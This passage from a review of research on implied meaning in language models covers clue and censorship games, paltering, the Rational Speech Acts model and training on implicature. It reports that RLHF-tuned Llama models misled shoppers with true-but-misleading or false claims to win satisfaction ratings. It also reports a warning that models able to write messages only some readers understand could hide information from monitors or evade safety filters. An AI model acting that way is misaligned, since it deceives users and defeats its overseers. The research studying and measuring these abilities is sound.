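This version of the game mainly requires the storyteller to judge how difficult a clue is. Suppose each of the three guessers independently solves a clue with probability p. All three solve it with probability p³, and none do with probability (1 − p)³. If p is 0.9, all three guessers solve 73 percent of clues, making them too obvious, and 27 percent work, which is close to GPT-5's results. If p is 0.5, 75 percent work. A storyteller could therefore do very well by writing clues that any guesser has an even chance of solving, without considering what a particular guesser knows.

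### Using what one listener knows

In another version of the game, the storyteller must attend more closely to individual listeners. Ahuja and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same ten short stories and told each copy that the other knew them. The other two players, both Gemini-2.5-Flash, did not have the stories. The storyteller could therefore allude to a story that only its partner would recognise. For a turkey card, for example, Gemini-2.5-Pro referred to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories.

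The share of obvious clues fell by 30 to 50 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their storytelling scores were still about half the maximum, partly because many clues mentioned a story but also described the card well enough for everyone to recognise it.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro the same stories but did not always tell each model that the other had them. Both models could remember the last three rounds, so each could in principle have inferred from the other's allusions that they shared the stories.

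| Storyteller | Told of the shared stories | Clues that used a story (%) | Reasoning that showed awareness of sharing (%) | Storytelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 92.7 | 90.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes | 96.2 | 96.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

Neither model showed much sign of working out that it shared the stories. Gemini-2.5-Pro still scored well because it kept alluding to them, apparently just because they were in its input. GPT-5 mostly stopped using them. This was not unreasonable, since the prompt described the stories as niche and included a warning that other players might not know them. The figures for awareness are also uncertain, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning.

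### Writing under a censor

In the hardest test, The Aesopian Author, a model writes stories about a subject, such as democracy, that an imaginary state has banned. One reader, the critic, should recognise the banned subject, while another, the inquisitor, should see only something the state encourages, such as praise of the monarch. Gemini-2.5-Pro plays both readers. The critic keeps all the author's earlier stories, but the inquisitor has only a profile of the author and notes on its own past verdicts, so the author can build up a meaning over several stories. The author gets up to ten attempts, and the game ends early if both readers detect the banned subject three times.

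GPT-5 did best, succeeding with an average of 2.2 stories out of ten, compared with 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.85 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. An author instructed to write only praise averaged 0.4 successes, so the critic occasionally found a hidden message that the author had not intended. GPT-5 succeeded only after it stopped writing stories and switched to texts such as neutral official manuals, which the critic took as parody. It never succeeded when the profile said that the author opposed the state.

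### How far a game resembles conversation

An obvious clue loses the game, but in most conversations a speaker needs the hint to be obvious. Someone who says "I'd rather just go to bed" wants the person who invited them to understand, and would be glad if everyone else in the room did too. So although 75 percent of GPT-5's clues were solved by all the guessers, this isn't evidence that it can't write a polite refusal. The game is closer to less common situations where only some listeners are meant to understand, such as parents discussing a present in front of a child, or a private joke at a party.

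As with ordinary indirect answers, the speaker in the game still has to predict what a particular listener will conclude from limited information. A speaker can also misjudge this and hint too faintly, as GPT-4o did when readers missed the implied comments in situations it had written for Arai and Ren.

Ahuja and colleagues told the models in the prompt that only some listeners should understand the hint, whereas in conversation a speaker has to notice without being told that a subject calls for one. The researchers did not test people, so nobody knows how well humans would do on the same cards. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

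### True sentences that mislead

A speaker who can predict what a listener will infer can use that ability to mislead. For example, someone who plans to go to a party anyway might answer an invitation with "I have to work." This is paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how preference tuning affects paltering.

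One study used simulated shopping conversations in which the assistant has information about the features of three products and the customer sees only the prices. It compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each reply contained paltering (misleading with true statements), empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers or unsupported claims.

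In one conversation, a customer wants a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust, and asks which one is cheapest. Vacuums A and C have the filter, and the assistant's information about vacuum B does not mention the filter type. Before tuning, Llama-3-8b replied that A and C had the filter and that C, at $302, was the cheaper of the two. After tuning, it recommended B, at $268, as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", and added that C was also great but a bit more expensive.

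Grice's maxim of quantity explains why the second reply misleads. Customers expect a shop assistant who knows that C has the filter to say so. The customer will therefore conclude that the assistant has no better information about C than about B, and that price is the main difference between them. The word "may" keeps the recommendation literally true. But the reply also calls B a popular choice, which nothing in the assistant's information supports, so it is not a pure case of paltering.

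After tuning, paltering rose by 57.8 percent in the shopping conversations. It rose by only 7.9 percent on 2,400 prompts covering 100 assistant roles, such as financial adviser and car salesperson, and by 4.1 percent on political questions. During the same training, the share of shopping replies with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent.

The tuned models also made many more plainly false or unsupported claims. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8 percent of the time before tuning and 67.9 percent afterwards. The tuned model had become less likely to report what its information showed, though it was not much more confused about the products when asked separately.

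Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of misleading language harmed customers, using a regression on how well their purchases suited them. Paltering in a reply reduced the customer's benefit by 0.49 points before tuning and 0.89 after. The reduction from unsupported claims stayed about the same, at 0.58 and 0.53, so paltering became the most harmful of the four kinds. The estimate for paltering may partly reflect when it occurs. If models palter most when no product meets the customer's needs, those customers would have done badly whatever the assistant said.

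Paltering is also hard to identify. When ten people judged each of 30 replies, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11). The o3-mini judge matched the majority view 70 percent of the time. The low agreement is unsurprising, because the people saw only the question and the reply, and to recognise a misleading omission a reader has to know what the speaker left out.

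Asking models to reason step by step did not help. It raised GPT-4o-mini's paltering by 11.5 percent on the prompts with 100 assistant roles. Telling that model it also had to serve a company's interests raised paltering by 9.7 percent.

The tuned models were small, and their training rewarded customers' reactions before the customers could find out whether the product had the filter. The results therefore don't show that preference tuning always has this effect, or how often it happens in commercial assistants, but they do show that ratings given straight after a conversation can reward a false impression. *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tried showing human or model raters a simulation of what happens next before they gave their ratings. This made the assistants considerably more useful to users than standard RLHF did, while satisfaction stayed high.

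### Should an assistant be explicit?

One argument for explicit assistants is that implicatures are riskier than plain statements. Green and Carberry's readers interpreted the indirect answers correctly but were often unsure, and the indirect versions in DIRECT lost the original intention 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for the direct ones. An assistant also shares less common ground with a user than a friend does, so it has less information for predicting what the user will infer. When an implicature misleads a user, the user can't point to a false sentence, so the mistake is harder to detect and easier to deny.

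Ahuja and colleagues also argue that a model that can write messages only some readers understand could hide information from people who monitor it, or get harmful content past a safety filter. They support testing models for this ability but strongly advise against training them to have it, partly because training a model in one kind of bad behaviour can lead to others.

The argument for producing implicatures is that people need them for ordinary purposes. Refusals, bad news and disagreement can embarrass either person, and hinting lets both avoid saying the awkward part. Takayama and colleagues cite a study of a spoken dialogue system in which about as many users preferred indirect replies as direct ones. Indirect answers can also be shorter, as in the example of Mark and the measles. In fiction, characters who state exactly what they feel are usually badly written, and Ahuja and colleagues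 cite earlier studies that found stories by language models too direct.

Hota and Jokinen found that people prefer replies that respond to their implied meaning, but this does not show that people prefer replies that contain implicatures. An assistant can recognise an unstated request for advice and then give the advice in plain words.

Part of the disagreement goes away if we separate what an assistant says on its own behalf from what it writes for someone else. When it reports that a restaurant is full, it can be both tactful and clear with a few extra words, as in "No, I'm afraid they're full until Friday." But a user who wants help turning down a dinner invitation, or writing a quarrel between two sisters, may need text that implies things, and an assistant that can only be explicit will write it badly. This distinction does not answer the safety argument, because a model that learns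 to write hints for a novelist could also use them elsewhere.

Explicit wording does not prevent implicatures either. If someone has received one of several letters and is asked whether the letters have come, "yes" is false and a bare "no" suggests that none has. In the vacuum cleaner conversation, a customer who asks which models have a HEPA filter and hears "Option C has one" will conclude that A does not, although it does. The reply is true, but to avoid misleading the customer, the assistant must predict that conclusion and also mention A.

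## Computing an implicature from what the speaker could have said instead

A customer who hears "Option C has one" and concludes that A has no HEPA filter is comparing the reply with "A and C have one", which the assistant could have said instead. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model makes this comparison mathematically. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model for games with a few objects and words, and *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) described a more general version. The researcher lists the situations the speaker might have in mind, the things the speaker could say, and which utterances are true in which situations. The model then calculates the probability of each situation given what the listener heard.

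### The three formulas

Here w is a situation and u is an utterance. The symbol ∝ means we compute the value on the right for every option and divide each by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The literal listener rules out the situations in which the utterance is false and treats the rest as equally likely:

L₀(w|u) ∝ 1 if u is true in w, and 0 if it is false

The speaker knows the situation and prefers utterances that would lead a literal listener to it:

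S(u|w) ∝ L₀(w|u)^α

The rationality parameter α sets how strong this preference is. At α = 1 the speaker chooses utterances in proportion to how well they inform the listener, and when α is large the speaker almost always picks the best one.

The pragmatic listener hears the utterance and reasons backwards to the situation that probably led the speaker to choose it:

L₁(w|u) ∝ S(u|w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, meaning how likely the listener thought the situation was before the speaker said anything.

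Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, matches parts of the model to Grice's maxims. Giving false utterances zero probability corresponds to quality, and preferring informative ones corresponds to quantity. Many versions also penalize long or difficult wording, which covers part of manner.

### A film with good music

Suppose someone asks "Was the film good?" and hears "The music was good." The speaker either liked the film, including the music, or liked only the music. The possible replies are "I liked it", which is true only if the speaker liked the film, and "The music was good", which is true either way. With equal priors and α = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

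1. After "I liked it", the literal listener is certain that the speaker liked the film. After "The music was good", the literal listener gives each situation 1/2.
2. For a speaker who liked the film, "I liked it" has a weight of 1 and "The music was good" has a weight of 1/2. Dividing by the total of 3/2 gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.
3. A speaker who liked only the music cannot truthfully say "I liked it", so they say "The music was good" with probability 1.
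4. The pragmatic listener hears "The music was good" and multiplies by the priors. Liking the film gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and liking only the music gets 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The total is 2/3, so the probability that the speaker liked only the music is 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 3/4.

The words alone leave the listener at 1/2, and the comparison with "I liked it" adds the rest.

With α = 4, the weight of "The music was good" for someone who liked the film falls to (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The weights total 17/16, so this speaker gives the reply with probability 1/17. The equal priors cancel, and the listener's probability for "liked only the music" is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/17) = 17/18. A higher α makes the listener more confident in this conclusion because the listener expects the speaker to choose words more carefully.

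With α = 1 again, a listener who knows the speaker's taste might start out 80 percent sure that they liked the film. Multiplying the probability of the reply by the listener's prior gives 1/3 × 0.8 = 4/15 for liking the film and 1 × 0.2 = 3/15 for liking only the music. The reply therefore raises the probability of "liked only the music" from 20 percent to 3/7, or about 43 percent, but the listener still thinks it more likely that the speaker liked the film.

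Degen notes that models differ on whether the literal listener also uses the prior. If it does, someone who liked the film says "The music was good" with probability 0.8/1.8 = 4/9, and the final figure is 9/25 instead of 3/7. Degen also reports early evidence that, for words like "some", people's prior beliefs affect their interpretation less than the basic model predicts. One extension explains this by letting the listener conclude that the situation is unusual. In the film example, a listener who hears only about the music might decide that this film was not to the speaker's usual taste.

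In another extension, the implicature depends on the question, because the speaker tries to be informative only about what the listener asked. If the question had been "Was there anything good about it?", both replies would mean yes, and praise for the music would suggest much less about the rest of the film.

### How well the model predicts people's choices

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people, each of whom saw three objects that varied in two respects, such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another group heard a word such as "blue" and divided $100 among the objects it might refer to. A third group made the same bets after hearing an unknown word, which let the researchers measure the prior.

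The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 without the cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100, so obvious choices account for some of the match. The prior alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19.

A game with three faces has the same structure as the film example. One face has glasses and a hat, another has only glasses, and the third has neither. When a speaker who can mention only one feature says "my friend has glasses", the model gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4, because the speaker would probably have mentioned the hat if the friend had one. These results are good evidence for the arithmetic when everyone can see the options, but they do not show what a listener does when nobody has listed the options.

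### Using the same formulas to produce an implicature

The formula for S predicts what a speaker will say. But in the film example, a speaker who liked only the music has just one true reply, so they give it regardless of what the listener will conclude. To model a choice between hinting and being explicit, we can add a third reply, "I liked only the music". It is longer and blunter, so we assume this cuts its weight to a quarter. We keep equal priors and α = 1.

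For a speaker with a literal listener in mind, the hint "The music was good" has a weight of 1/2 and the explicit reply has a weight of 1 × 1/4, so the speaker hints two thirds of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears the hint gives "liked only the music" a probability of 2/3. A speaker who expects the listener to draw this inference raises the weight of the hint from 1/2 to 2/3, and so hints more often, 8/11 of the time, or about 73 percent.

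Green and Carberry's rules either allowed an omission or did not, whereas the speaker in RSA weighs how likely the listener is to get the point against the effort of spelling it out. Goodman and Frank report that real speakers in games like the one with the faces often say "glasses and no hat", and consider this a reasonable precaution if the listener might miss the implicature.

### When nobody has listed the options

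In conversation, nobody lists what the speaker could have said or meant. A person who praises only the music might dislike the film, might have slept through most of it, or might be avoiding an argument with someone who loved it. The model can't assign any probability to a meaning that is missing from its list. A missing reply is as serious a problem, because without "I liked it" the model has nothing to compare "The music was good" with, and the listener's probability stays at 1/2.

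A longer list of alternatives can also weaken the implicature. Suppose we add nine remarks that are true whether or not the speaker liked the film, such as "It was quite long", to the original two replies. With α = 1, someone who liked the film says "The music was good" with probability 1/12, and someone who liked only the music says it with probability 1/10. The listener's probability that the speaker liked only the music falls from 3/4 to 6/11, barely above even. Raising α to 4 increases it only to 13/18.

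According to *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026), researchers have usually written the options by hand, which ties a model to the examples they had in mind. They have also asked people for some of the missing information, but this is slow and expensive. A neural network can produce the options instead.

### Learned speakers and listeners

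In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) trained neural networks as the literal speaker and the literal listener. In their game, the system describes one of two pictures so that a person can pick it out. "The owl is wearing a hat" and "the owl is sitting in the tree" may both be true of the target picture, but only the second helps if the owl wears a hat in both pictures and the other picture has no tree.

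The speaker network sees only the target picture and writes a number of candidate descriptions. The listener network sees both pictures and estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to the right one. The system then chooses the description with the highest combined score:

p(speaker writes d)^λ × p(listener picks the target given d)^(1−λ)

The weight λ keeps the language natural. Without it, the system might find a string of words that triggers the right response in the listener network but means nothing to a person.

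People picked the right picture 81 percent of the time with this system and 69 percent with an earlier method. Each training caption described a single picture, so the ability to tell two pictures apart came from the comparison and not from examples of people doing it. But the game makes this much easier by supplying both possible meanings.

*Colors in Context* (2017) applied the approach to a listener, which is harder because the system must either reverse a speaker model or add another layer of reasoning to it. Fried and colleagues (2018) applied the approach to spatial instructions, and Degen cites their work as progress beyond small artificial examples.

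### A chatbot that imagines its listener

*Will I Sound Like Me?* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) applied RSA to open conversation. Each chatbot had a persona, a few sentences such as "I am a blonde girl with short hair", and its replies were supposed to be consistent with it. On 542 test conversations with 31 candidate replies each, three leading models ranked a reply that contradicted the persona first much more often than the true reply. The contradicting words had an average perplexity of 106.7, compared with 280.1 for the corresponding words in the true replies, so the models gave the wrong words higher probability. In one conversation, "brown" had a perplexity of 17 and "blonde" had 462.

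Kim and colleagues added an imaginary listener that estimates which of three personas the chatbot has, its real one or one of two "distractors" taken from other conversations. For each possible next word, the method multiplies the chatbot's ordinary probability by the listener's probability for the real persona, with an exponent like α that controls the listener's influence.

Suppose the chatbot's persona is blonde and it has written "Mine is" so far. The numbers here are invented. The ordinary model gives "brown" a probability of 0.06 and "blonde" 0.02, so it would write "brown". Under the two distractor personas, "brown" has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, and "blonde" has 0.004 and 0.006. If all three personas start out equally likely, the listener who hears "brown" gives the real persona a probability of 0.06/0.36, or 1/6, and the listener who hears "blonde" gives it 0.02/0.03, or 2/3.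 Multiplying these by the ordinary model's probabilities gives 0.010 for "brown" and 0.013 for "blonde", so the chatbot now writes "blonde".

Without any data labelled for contradiction, the method reduced contradictions in all three models, and the true reply ranked first more often. Results varied a lot with the choice of distractors, so the researchers trained a separate network to choose them. The possible meanings were still limited to a short list, this time of personas. Avoiding a contradiction is an easier goal than getting a listener to infer something new, so the results are only indirect evidence about implicature.

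### Letting a language model propose the options

A language model can write plausible alternatives for almost any situation. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a study of figurative language, gave small base models a scenario up to the point where a character speaks and had them write 50 things the character might say. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested language models as speakers that had to guide a listener to a target value on a scale. Adding RSA improved on both ordinary and chain-of-thought prompting, and the best model in each family did better with 32 alternatives than with 10. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) generates one set of alternatives for the speaker, who knows the goal of the utterance, and another for the listener, who does not.

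Tsvilodub and colleagues combined language models with fixed reasoning steps in a framework called SAGE. It follows rules instead of the RSA formulas but needs the same components. Some modules propose alternatives or interpretations, and others judge them, for instance by deciding whether a sentence is true.

One test used remarks such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", whose roundabout wording suggests that the killing was unusual. GPT-3.5 wrote three natural descriptions of each possible situation. A program then ruled out any situation that had a description simpler than the original remark, and chose the most typical situation left. This method was right about 80 percent of the time for both plain and roundabout remarks. GPT-3.5 on its own got the plain remarks right but almost always missed the implicature in the roundabout ones.

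Thirty-four people rated how natural the proposed wordings were on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they rated them about as natural as human-written wordings that suited the situation, and 24 points higher than human-written wordings that didn't. Nearly all of that lead came from typical situations. In unusual situations it was only 7 points, which could be chance.

Another test covered ordinary conversational implicatures. In one example, someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies "Alex sang a song", which suggests that the performance was dull. The program checked the reply against a list of Gricean assumptions, picked the most plausible violation, wrote four interpretations, and chose the answer option that most of them matched. Compared with asking the model directly, this raised accuracy for GPT-3.5 and the small Llama-3.1-8B but not for GPT-4o.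 With Llama, the program did best when it skipped the maxims and only proposed interpretations. Across the three models, the full version was only slightly more accurate than the one without maxims.

People's judgements help explain why the maxims added so little. When 91 people were asked whether replies broke particular assumptions, they usually said no, while GPT-3.5 almost always found a violation. Another 108 people rated GPT-3.5's interpretations about 11 points higher on average than the weaker of two human-written ones. Most of this lead came from replies with no implicature, where the model was 59 points ahead. For replies that gave too much information, its interpretations scored 12 points below the literal reading. The paper's main text reverses the 11-point difference, but its detailed results show the model ahead. The ratings are also noisy, since 83 percent of the raters failed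 an attention check, although excluding them gave a similar pattern.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that language models are better at proposing options than at judging them, at least with simple prompts. GPT-3.5 was 92.5 percent accurate at judging how typical a situation was, but only 82 percent accurate at judging whether one sentence followed from another. Errors of the second kind matter a great deal to RSA. In the film example, if a model wrongly judges "I liked it" true of someone who liked only the music, the two replies become interchangeable and the 3/4 drops to 1/2. Newer models may judge better, and the researchers deliberately did not use the strongest ones.

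### Which alternatives count

Critics can object that the modeler's choice of alternatives determines the result. In the film example, if "I liked only the music" took no extra effort to say, speakers in both situations would say "The music was good" with probability 1/3, so the implicature would disappear. The same difficulty arises for "some", because the speaker could also have said "some but not all".

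The usual reply is to penalize longer wording, which restores part of the implicature, as the 2/3 above shows. But the result then depends on the size of the penalty, which somebody has to set. Degen accepts that RSA is "not a theory of alternatives" and sees this as an advantage, because researchers can test which set of alternatives best predicts what people do. For example, people find "some" less natural for small groups when number words are available, and models fit people's judgements better when their alternatives include number words. This makes RSA a good tool for testing theories, but it is less useful to a chatbot, which needs suitable alternatives for a remark that nobody has studied.

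### The cost of comparing

Comparing alternatives also takes a lot of computation. With 50 alternatives and four possible meanings, a system needs 200 judgements to interpret a single remark. The imaginary listener in the persona chatbot has to run the ordinary model once per persona for each candidate word. Exact calculation becomes impractical when the lists grow very long.

Sampling candidates reduces the computation, and a few good ones may be enough. In Andreas and Klein's game, accuracy rose from 66 percent with one candidate description to 75 percent with 10 and 83 percent with 100, but only to 85 percent with 1,000. Developers can also train a model on the results of such comparisons, so that it doesn't have to repeat them for every reply. The extra computation may not be worthwhile for a strong model interpreting implicatures, since GPT-4o did just as well when asked directly. It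 seems more useful for producing language, where even the strongest speakers in *On the Same Wavelength?* benefited from more alternatives.

### Whether people reason this way

Even if a model matches people's average behaviour, individuals may not be calculating probabilities. Cognition and Culture's *Article for November*, an online discussion of probabilistic pragmatics, raises this doubt about a game in which a third of people thought "green" best fitted the green square and two thirds chose the green circle. That split could arise even if each person was sure of their answer. Frank and Goodman's participants could express doubt by splitting their bets, which partly answers the objection, but the published correlations still use averages.

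There is also evidence that people often don't reason very far. In several experiments that Goodman and Frank review, participants did no better than chance when a game required more layers of reasoning than the basic model has, though about 15 percent of people in another study seemed to reason more deeply. Speakers also make mistakes, work under time pressure and often ignore what the listener knows.

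Defenders reply that RSA describes the conclusions a listener should reach, not the mental steps for reaching them. RSA also assumes only that listeners treat speakers as rational, which can be a useful approximation even when speakers are not. Findings about children suggest that thinking of the alternatives may be harder than reasoning about them. Most five-year-olds in one study accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all of them had, yet three-year-olds showed signs of drawing the right inference in picture games like the one with the faces, where all the objects to choose from are in view.

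## Training models on implied meaning

Researchers disagree about how much a base model learns about implied meaning just from predicting text. The more it learns this way, the less further training on implied meaning can add.

### From base model to assistant

Yu and colleagues used ALTPRAG to track six open models through their training. In this test, a model explains what a speaker meant and why the speaker chose that wording. Each item has a situation and two replies with much the same meaning but different wording. In one item, a person leaving work on a Friday asks a colleague whether they are going to the gym. One reply is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up." The other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the rhetorical question also makes a joke of it, and a good explanation has to mention that.

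GPT-4o wrote 1,298 items with reference explanations, and the researchers kept the 650 that all three annotators approved. Each of these counts as two of the final 1,300 items, because a model has to explain both replies.

Yu and colleagues tested 22 models. Eighteen were the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of the six open models, and the other four were base models from the Qwen3 family. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different training stages of the same model side by side. The table shows how often it picked the version with more training.

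| Model | Instruction-tuned beat base (%) | Preference-tuned beat instruction-tuned (%) | Preference-tuned beat base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 73.1 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 43.2 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 67.6 | 55.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73.7 | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 |

Preference tuning helped every model. Instruction tuning helped all but the largest OLMo-2, whose base version won more often than its instruction-tuned version. GPT-4.1 most often chose a winner on the stated grounds that its explanation identified the speaker's goal. For preference-tuned models, GPT-4.1 cited attention to social roles and politeness more often than before tuning.

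Some of the gain may come from better explanations rather than better understanding. Preference tuning teaches a model to write answers that judges like, and GPT-4.1 may choose a fluent explanation over a clumsy one with the same insight. Two trained annotators judged 50 pairs for each comparison of stages, and their choices agreed moderately to well with GPT-4.1's (Cohen's kappa between 0.56 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). So the preference isn't peculiar to GPT-4.1, but people can favour fluent writing too.

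### The dispute over base models

Ruis and colleagues had found that base models did little better than guessing on LUDWIG, and concluded that learning to predict text had not yet produced the ability to interpret implicatures. Yu and colleagues concluded that base models already have much of this ability.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Half of the LUDWIG prompts give a base model no sign that it should answer "yes" or "no". The ALTPRAG prompt begins with general instructions and sample exchanges that help a base model behave like an assistant. It also states that the reply has a pragmatic intention and asks what that intention is.

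The scores also aren't directly comparable. A model that guesses on LUDWIG gets 50 percent, but nobody knows what an uninformed explanation would score on ALTPRAG. "The speaker wants to sound friendly" would fit many of the replies and might earn several points, so a score of 6 out of 10 shows less ability than it seems to.

The models had changed as well. Yu and colleagues ran the LUDWIG test on newer base models, again without examples, and got much higher scores than Ruis and colleagues had:

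| Base model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (tested by Ruis and colleagues) | 175 billion | 57.7 |
| OPT (tested by Ruis and colleagues) | 13 billion | 61.0 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 69.5 |
| OLMo-2 | 7 billion | 71.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 75.5 |

The smallest Qwen3 model beat GPT-3, which has nearly 300 times as many parameters. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the amount and quality of training text. On ALTPRAG, a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), scored 6.48, while OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion, scored 6.13. The two families also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of text. The newer models may also have seen some LUDWIG items during training, since the dialogues had been public for years.

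The two findings therefore mostly concern different generations of models. Based on how accuracy rose with size, Ruis and colleagues had suggested that base models might acquire the ability at a much larger scale. Newer base models have acquired some of it at a smaller size, but the best still scored more than ten points below the human average of 86.2 percent.

### Preference tuning for implied meaning

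Besides general instruction and preference tuning, researchers have tried training models specifically on implied meaning. In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argued for preference tuning over supervised training and reported that it improved pragmatic ability with almost no loss of general ability. One version of their method trains only the model's deeper layers, the later stages of calculation between reading a text and predicting the next word, and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. In their strongest setting, they trained the model on SocialIQA, a set of human-annotated questions about social situations.

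The method uses direct preference optimization, which needs a preferred answer W and a rejected answer L for each question. Training minimises

−log σ(β[ψ(W) − ψ(L)])

where ψ(W) is the logarithm of how much more probable the tuned model makes answer W than the original model did, and ψ(L) is the same for L. As before, σ turns a number into a probability, and β controls how far the tuned model may move from the original.

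Suppose β is 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so ψ is 0 for both answers and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If tuning doubles the probability of W and halves that of L, ψ(W) − ψ(L) is log 4, σ of this difference is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss would be the same if tuning halved the probability of W and cut that of L to an eighth of its original value. The loss depends only on the difference in ψ, so a model can lower it by becoming less likely to write the bad answer, without becoming more likely to write the good one.

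### Learning from explanations

A label such as "yes" gives a model the right answer but not the reasoning behind it. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models on explanations as well. In one example, someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and gets the reply "Can birds fly?" The explanation is that the answer to the second question is obviously yes, so the person replying means yes to the first question too.

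The training data started with questions from Circa and LUDWIG, for which GPT-4o-mini wrote extra indirect answers. Given each question, its indirect answer and the correct label, the same model then wrote an explanation leading to the label. Preference tuning also needed bad explanations, but GPT-4o-mini kept defending the correct label even when given the wrong one. So a linguist wrote 50 templates imitating someone who misunderstands a flouted conversational maxim, for example by treating an indirect answer as irrelevant.

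Sravanthi and colleagues then trained three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, either on labels alone or on explanations followed by labels. The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100, on Circa and two sets of machine-written answers.

| Model | No further training | Supervised, labels | Supervised, explanations | Preference tuning, labels | Preference tuning, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
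| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

Adding explanations to the labels improved scores in five of the six comparisons. The average gain across all six was about 11 points, but more than half of that came from supervised training of the Llama model, which scored worse after training on labels alone than with no training. The average gain in the other five comparisons was about 6 points. Explanations lowered Gemma's score under preference tuning. Sravanthi and colleagues suggest that preference tuning pushes a model away from the bad answer more strongly than towards the good one, and that long explanations may increase this imbalance.

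The best Gemma model matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without special training, which scored 93.1. So a small model can learn the task, but GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the test answers, as it had the answers Gemma trained on. On the original LUDWIG items, Gemma's score rose from 61.4 to 76.4, though its training data included new answers to LUDWIG's questions.

The benefit also extended to tasks that were not in the training data. Sravanthi and colleagues report an average gain of 16.1 points on these tasks, but this compares training with explanations to training with labels, which sometimes made the model worse. Compared with the untrained Gemma, supervised training with explanations raised the average on three sets of mostly figurative sentences only from 59.0 to 62.3. The gain was far larger on working out what a word refers to, from 15.8 to 69.3, though the untrained model may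 have scored so low because it had trouble with the answer format.

To test whether the reasoning mattered, the researchers replaced the good explanations with the bad ones. After supervised training on these, F1 fell as low as 2. Guessing between yes and no would score about 50, which suggests that the model nearly always gave the opposite answer or produced something unreadable. Because the bad explanations argue for the wrong answer, the drop shows that models follow the explanations they train on, but not that a correct answer needs correct reasoning.

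GPT-4o-mini also checked the explanations that Gemma wrote after training. It judged 96 percent of them sound when Gemma answered correctly and 29 percent sound when it answered wrongly. In one example of a sound explanation with a wrong answer, a person asked about weekend plans replies that they have a number of things to do. Gemma explained that this suggested several activities but then answered "No".

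### A model that writes its own training problems

Those methods depend on labels from people or explanations from a stronger model. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, removed both. Their method, PragReST, has a model write its own problems, solve them and learn from the solutions. For Qwen3-14B, it works as follows:

1. **Writing problems.** The model lists 1,000 topics, such as healthy meal preparation. For each one, it writes a problem in each of six categories, which include implicature, metaphor and social convention. A problem consists of a situation, a question and a short answer, and there are 6,000 in all.
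2. **Filtering.** The same model judges whether each problem is good, including whether the answer requires more than a literal reading. The researchers subtract its probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes", and keep the 3,000 problems with the highest results.
3. **Reasoning about alternatives.** The researchers add an instruction telling the model to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. If a speaker says only "The music was good", for instance, the model could reason that someone who liked the film would probably have said so. The original model then checks each final answer against the one from step 1, and 2,816 solutions pass.
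4. **Supervised training without the instruction.** The model trains on 2,759 of these solutions, but the researchers delete the instruction from the problems. The model therefore has to learn to compare alternatives without being told to.
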